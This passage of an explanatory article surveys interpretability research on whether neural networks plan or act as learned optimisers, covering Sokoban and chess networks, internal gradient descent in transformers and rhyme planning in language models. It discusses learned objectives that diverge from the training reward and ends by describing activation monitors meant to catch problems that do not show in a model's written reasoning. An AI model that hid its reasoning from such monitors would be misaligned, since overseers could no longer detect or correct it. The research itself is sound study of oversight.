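The simple program is usually a linear probe, which gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted values and makes a guess from the total. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't do the network's computation itself. A powerful program might solve a puzzle from a picture of the board, so its success would be no evidence about the network.

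Even a simple probe can suggest planning where there is none. A probe attached to the repair box's sensor wires would predict the next repair perfectly, although the box plans nothing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's later outputs, even though counting in twos needs no plan.

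A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban shows how large the gap between prediction and influence can be. In the game, an agent on a small grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes on the network, then edited its activations to change what each probe predicted. In the table, a perfect prediction score is 100, and the causal effect is the percentage of cases where the agent's action changed to match the edit. Edits that would make the agent push a box into an obvious dead end usually fail, so in the best case, a trial counts as a success if any alternative edit works.

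| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicts almost as well as the one for box directions, but editing box directions changes the action nine times as often. As in the compression test, a weak effect may only mean that a second copy of the information still guides the action. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the activations for the current square and suspect that those for other squares still conflicted with the edit.

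Chance is another source of error. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, if someone tests 1,000 activations and each has a 1 in 100 chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative explanations.

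### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied such tests to a Sokoban-playing network with a 2019 design called DRC. The network learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer.

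The researchers looked in the agent's memory for two predictions about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Together, the predictions for all the squares describe a plan. Linear probes recovered both predictions from the memory far better than probes that saw only the board. Probes that read one square's memory did almost as well as probes that read a block of nine, so the network stores each prediction in the memory for the square it concerns.

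To test whether the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the longer route. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

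| Layer | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and some worked far better than others. The 56.2% for box routes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own. The evidence for box routes is strongest in the last layer.

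The plans also improved when the network had more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the network ran through its layers 15 extra times, and the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely. During training, the agent began to solve extra levels with this additional time at about the same point that its plans became decodable.

In their own DRC network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent had also learned to gain time. It often walked in circles before pushing a box, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

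Extra time could also help a network that doesn't compare alternatives. Information moves only about one square each time it passes through a layer, so a signal from a distant target may take several rounds to reach a box. The improvement fits what we would expect from planning, but it doesn't show which method the network uses. The benefit of extra steps also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, which suggests that the network doesn't work like A*.

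### How the network extends and abandons plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's method without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square, and most have a meaning a person can recognise. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Taufeeque and colleagues call the channels that hold future moves "path channels". Some cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square if one box has to pass through it before another.

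The plan develops through five processes:

1. The part of the network that processes the board places short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
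4. A negative value at a blocked end spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can grow in its place.
5. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, until only the strongest remains.

In one test level, on a 20-by-20 board, the network abandoned a path it had begun to plan. The path grew backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. Negative values spread back towards the junction, after which the path grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the planned path went through the wall instead.

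They then repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was fading next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected a weaker result for short-term channels, where negative values also help choose between directions.

To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what channels had carried over from the previous step, while still letting the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Since erasing more channels might do more harm whatever they contain, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as erasing the 37 non-path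 channels.

Editing path channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. Direct edits made the network take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3% of cases for box directions and 53.2% for agent directions, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. A weak causal result can therefore come from a poor probe, even when the network does contain the component.

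The same connections operate at every square, so this account applies to all levels. It also explains some failures on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 training boards, where long paths faded before they were complete. The network could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. They also found similar channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

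Their account is incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that a learned optimiser can exist in an agent. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the same work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more cautious about the value function. They say they can identify the plans, a model of how moves change the board and "sort of a value function".

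A value function gives a number for how good a position or action is. The path channels resemble one because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the strongest direction is selected. But the strength of a path doesn't measure the reward it would bring. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so a proper value function would give a longer route a lower number. The network normally picks the shorter route because paths grow one square at a time, so a shorter one connects sooner.

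Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They loaded both routes into the network's memory with a few squares missing from each. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how the network plans, and it disappears when a long route starts out as close to complete as a short one.

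Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimiser requires both a search through options and an explicitly represented objective. The network fits the search requirement well, because it represents competing routes at the same time, discards blocked ones and selects one. Whether it meets the objective requirement is more doubtful. It clearly represents the targets, but it has no separate score that ranks complete plans by the reward they would earn. Whether the network counts as a learned optimiser depends on how explicit the objective has to be.

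In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and their probe for the value of each plan failed. The later study did find rival routes side by side, so the earlier failure to find them was not good evidence that they were absent. The value probe's failure is less surprising now, since the network may not represent such a value.

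The difference between the trained preference and the reward is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows why the reward is an unreliable guide to a network's objective. Someone who knew only the reward would expect the agent to take the 7-square route every time.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network is small, with about 1.3 million weights, and its memory has the same layout as the game. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a stronger player, the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also uses a conventional tree search, but they examined the network alone.

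Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. They then used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different position and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the activations at squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move. They followed only one line per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

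*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network considers several lines of play, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looked varied greatly between positions.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network fails to keep the correct solution. It concludes that learned priors (habits about which moves are usually good) can override look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a planning component and still act on its priors instead.

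### Beliefs and subgoals

Chess and Sokoban players can see the whole position, so networks that play these games don't need to infer a hidden state. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues studied transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The transformers had learned to predict symbols from a process with hidden states, and the researchers found that a linear probe could recover the belief state, the probabilities of those hidden states.

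Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found something similar for goals. They trained networks to predict the next action of agents that had to visit coloured locations in a particular order. Some agents moved around a grid and others were simulated four-legged robots. The training data did not include the agents' goals, but in the grid world a linear probe could still identify the location an agent was heading for, and its predictions became more confident as the agent's moves provided more evidence.

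They then inserted a small linear controller between two layers of the network. They trained one controller for each subgoal and left the original weights unchanged. By switching on the right controllers in sequence, they could make the network complete tasks that were longer than those in training and had the subgoals in new orders. Another network learned to generate the controllers and switch between them without being told the subgoals.

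The probe remained accurate up to the final layer, but the controllers worked best near the middle of the network. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that several later layers are needed to turn a subgoal into individual actions. A tester who chose the layer where the probe was most accurate could therefore intervene too late.

These controllers are weaker evidence than the edits to the Sokoban network, because training a controller may add something the network did not use before. A small linear change is unlikely to contain all the skills needed to make a robot walk, so the network must already have most of them. The experiment doesn't show that the network selects its subgoals the same way when nobody is steering it.

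### Optimisation within a forward pass

A transformer can also solve an optimisation problem without choosing an action in the world. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained transformers on simple sequences and reverse-engineered them. They found that the networks set up a learning objective while processing a single input, then reduced it with a form of gradient descent during that same processing.

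For example, suppose each number in a sequence is the previous one multiplied by an unknown factor, and the input so far is 1, 2, 4. The internal objective could be the error a guessed factor makes on these numbers. If the guess starts at 0 and each step halves its distance from the correct factor of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the correct value of 8.

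Such a network has a more definite objective than the Sokoban network, but the objective concerns only the accuracy of its predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues accept similar work as an example of learned optimisation, though they don't consider it agentic. The network fits the structural definition of a learned optimiser, but this doesn't imply that it can steer events outside itself.

### Planning in language models

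Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they could still choose a later word in advance and lead up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model had an internal representation of "rabbit" that controlled both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it, and changing the representation changed both.

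Hanna and Ameisen define planning by these two effects. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

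They tested both effects with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model can reliably continue with "an" instead of "a" only if it has already selected a word like "accountant". They compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found features, or patterns of activation, that represented the planned word. When they set these features to zero, the models wrote "an" less often. When they multiplied them by five in cases where a model had failed, it wrote "an" much more often. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.

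The word "accountant" might simply have a direct statistical association with "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planned word's features while keeping the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so the planned word's features act largely through intermediate features, including ones for choosing the article.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning over longer distances. Given 985 first lines of couplets, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but they didn't adapt the rest of the line to the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen artificially strengthened a planned word in ordinary prose, the models showed forward and backward planning, and larger models showed more of it.

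Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about rhymes. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported evidence of planning across this range. They steered each model by adding the average difference between two sets of activations, and this changed both the final rhyme and the words before it. Both studies could be right if a model can adapt its wording to a rhyme that researchers put into its activations but seldom prepares one so early by itself.

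The location of a plan can also change as the model reads. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can find information about a planned word from places where changing that information affects the output. There is evidence that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the place where changes affect the output moves to the line break before the second line. A tester who examined only the last word of the first line might miss the plan.

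Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the best current ones. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It must therefore do more of the work internally, but this alone doesn't show whether that work includes comparing plans.

### Which components the studies found

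The table sorts the main evidence by component. "Causal" means an intervention changed the output as predicted, "decoded" means a probe recovered the information, and "traced" means researchers worked out a mechanism from the network itself. A dash means the study did not establish the component separately. The state lies outside the network, so its column covers a model of how the state changes. Observation has no column because the experimenters supply the input. The actuation column covers only the step from a plan to the network's output.

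| Study | State | Encoding | Evaluation | Planning | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | decoded | decoded | examples only | causal | – |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | – | decoded | sought, not found | causal | – |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | partly traced | causal | partly traced | causal | causal |
| Jenner and colleagues | – | – | – | causal, one line of play | – |
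| Shai and colleagues | – | decoded | – | – | – |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | – | decoded | subgoals, with added controllers | – | – |
| von Oswald and colleagues | – | – | traced, for prediction error | traced, for prediction error | – |
| Hanna and Ameisen | – | – | – | causal, mostly short range | – |
| Maar and colleagues | – | – | – | causal, by steering | – |

For networks that act, the evidence is weakest for evaluation. Researchers can check a plan they have read from a network more easily than an objective, because the network's later moves or words show whether they read the plan correctly. An objective leaves no such direct record, and many objectives can favour the same plan.

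### Heuristics that approximate a search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research programme in winter 2022, interprets such results differently. It compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper search and relies on rules of thumb, many of which came from careful searches in the past. On this view, networks contain a messy collection of heuristics that approximate parts of a search, and learned optimisation is a matter of degree.

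The main argument is that a network without loops runs each layer only once, so it would need a separate copy of a search procedure in every layer that used it. Heuristics may be a better use of the same weights. The essay also points out that AlphaGo Zero's network still plays Go very well without the tree search. Good heuristics could explain this, but so could a search inside the network.

The essay predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess or small optimisation problems won't solve them by applying the same procedure repeatedly. The Sokoban network does apply the same connections repeatedly to extend its paths, but it is recurrent, and the essay says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The chess network is a fairer test, but researchers haven't yet described its method in enough detail to settle the question.

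The Sokoban network also provides some evidence for the heuristic view. It favours straight paths, breaks ties through uneven weights and chooses short routes without measuring their length. Describing it as a search explains how it recovers from a blocked path, but would wrongly predict that it always compares routes by length.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, give a reason to expect search in some networks and heuristics in others. Suppose training can provide $B$ bits of optimisation in total, spread over $N$ kinds of problem that each need a different policy. Heuristics alone then provide $B/N$ bits per problem. If producing a search procedure costs $c$ bits of training, and the procedure adds $s$ bits each time it runs, the total for each problem is

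$$\frac{B-c}{N}+s.$$

This is better than heuristics alone when $N > c/s$. For example, if the search takes 200 bits to produce and adds 10 bits to each problem, it is worthwhile for more than 20 kinds of problem. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also expect memory and loops to favour learned search, and limits on running time to favour heuristics. They would expect search in a network like the Sokoban one, which has loops and was trained on 900,000 different levels.

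They also warn that optimisers have no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one. A reader of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggested asking instead what kinds of cognitive work a network does, how it does that work and towards what ends. The Sokoban studies provide much of this information, even though people can still disagree about whether to call the networks optimisers.

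Researchers also disagree about how far such detailed explanations can extend to large networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters by studying them directly. The Sokoban results partly fit this view, because the network's own channels were better targets for intervention than the probes. But to explain how a plan grows or fades, Taufeeque and colleagues had to study the connections between channels as well as label the channels themselves.

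Lindsey describes a more cautious position. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand completely how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it now gives more priority to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. A monitor can be useful if it reliably predicts bad behaviour, even when nobody knows whether the activations it reads cause that behaviour.
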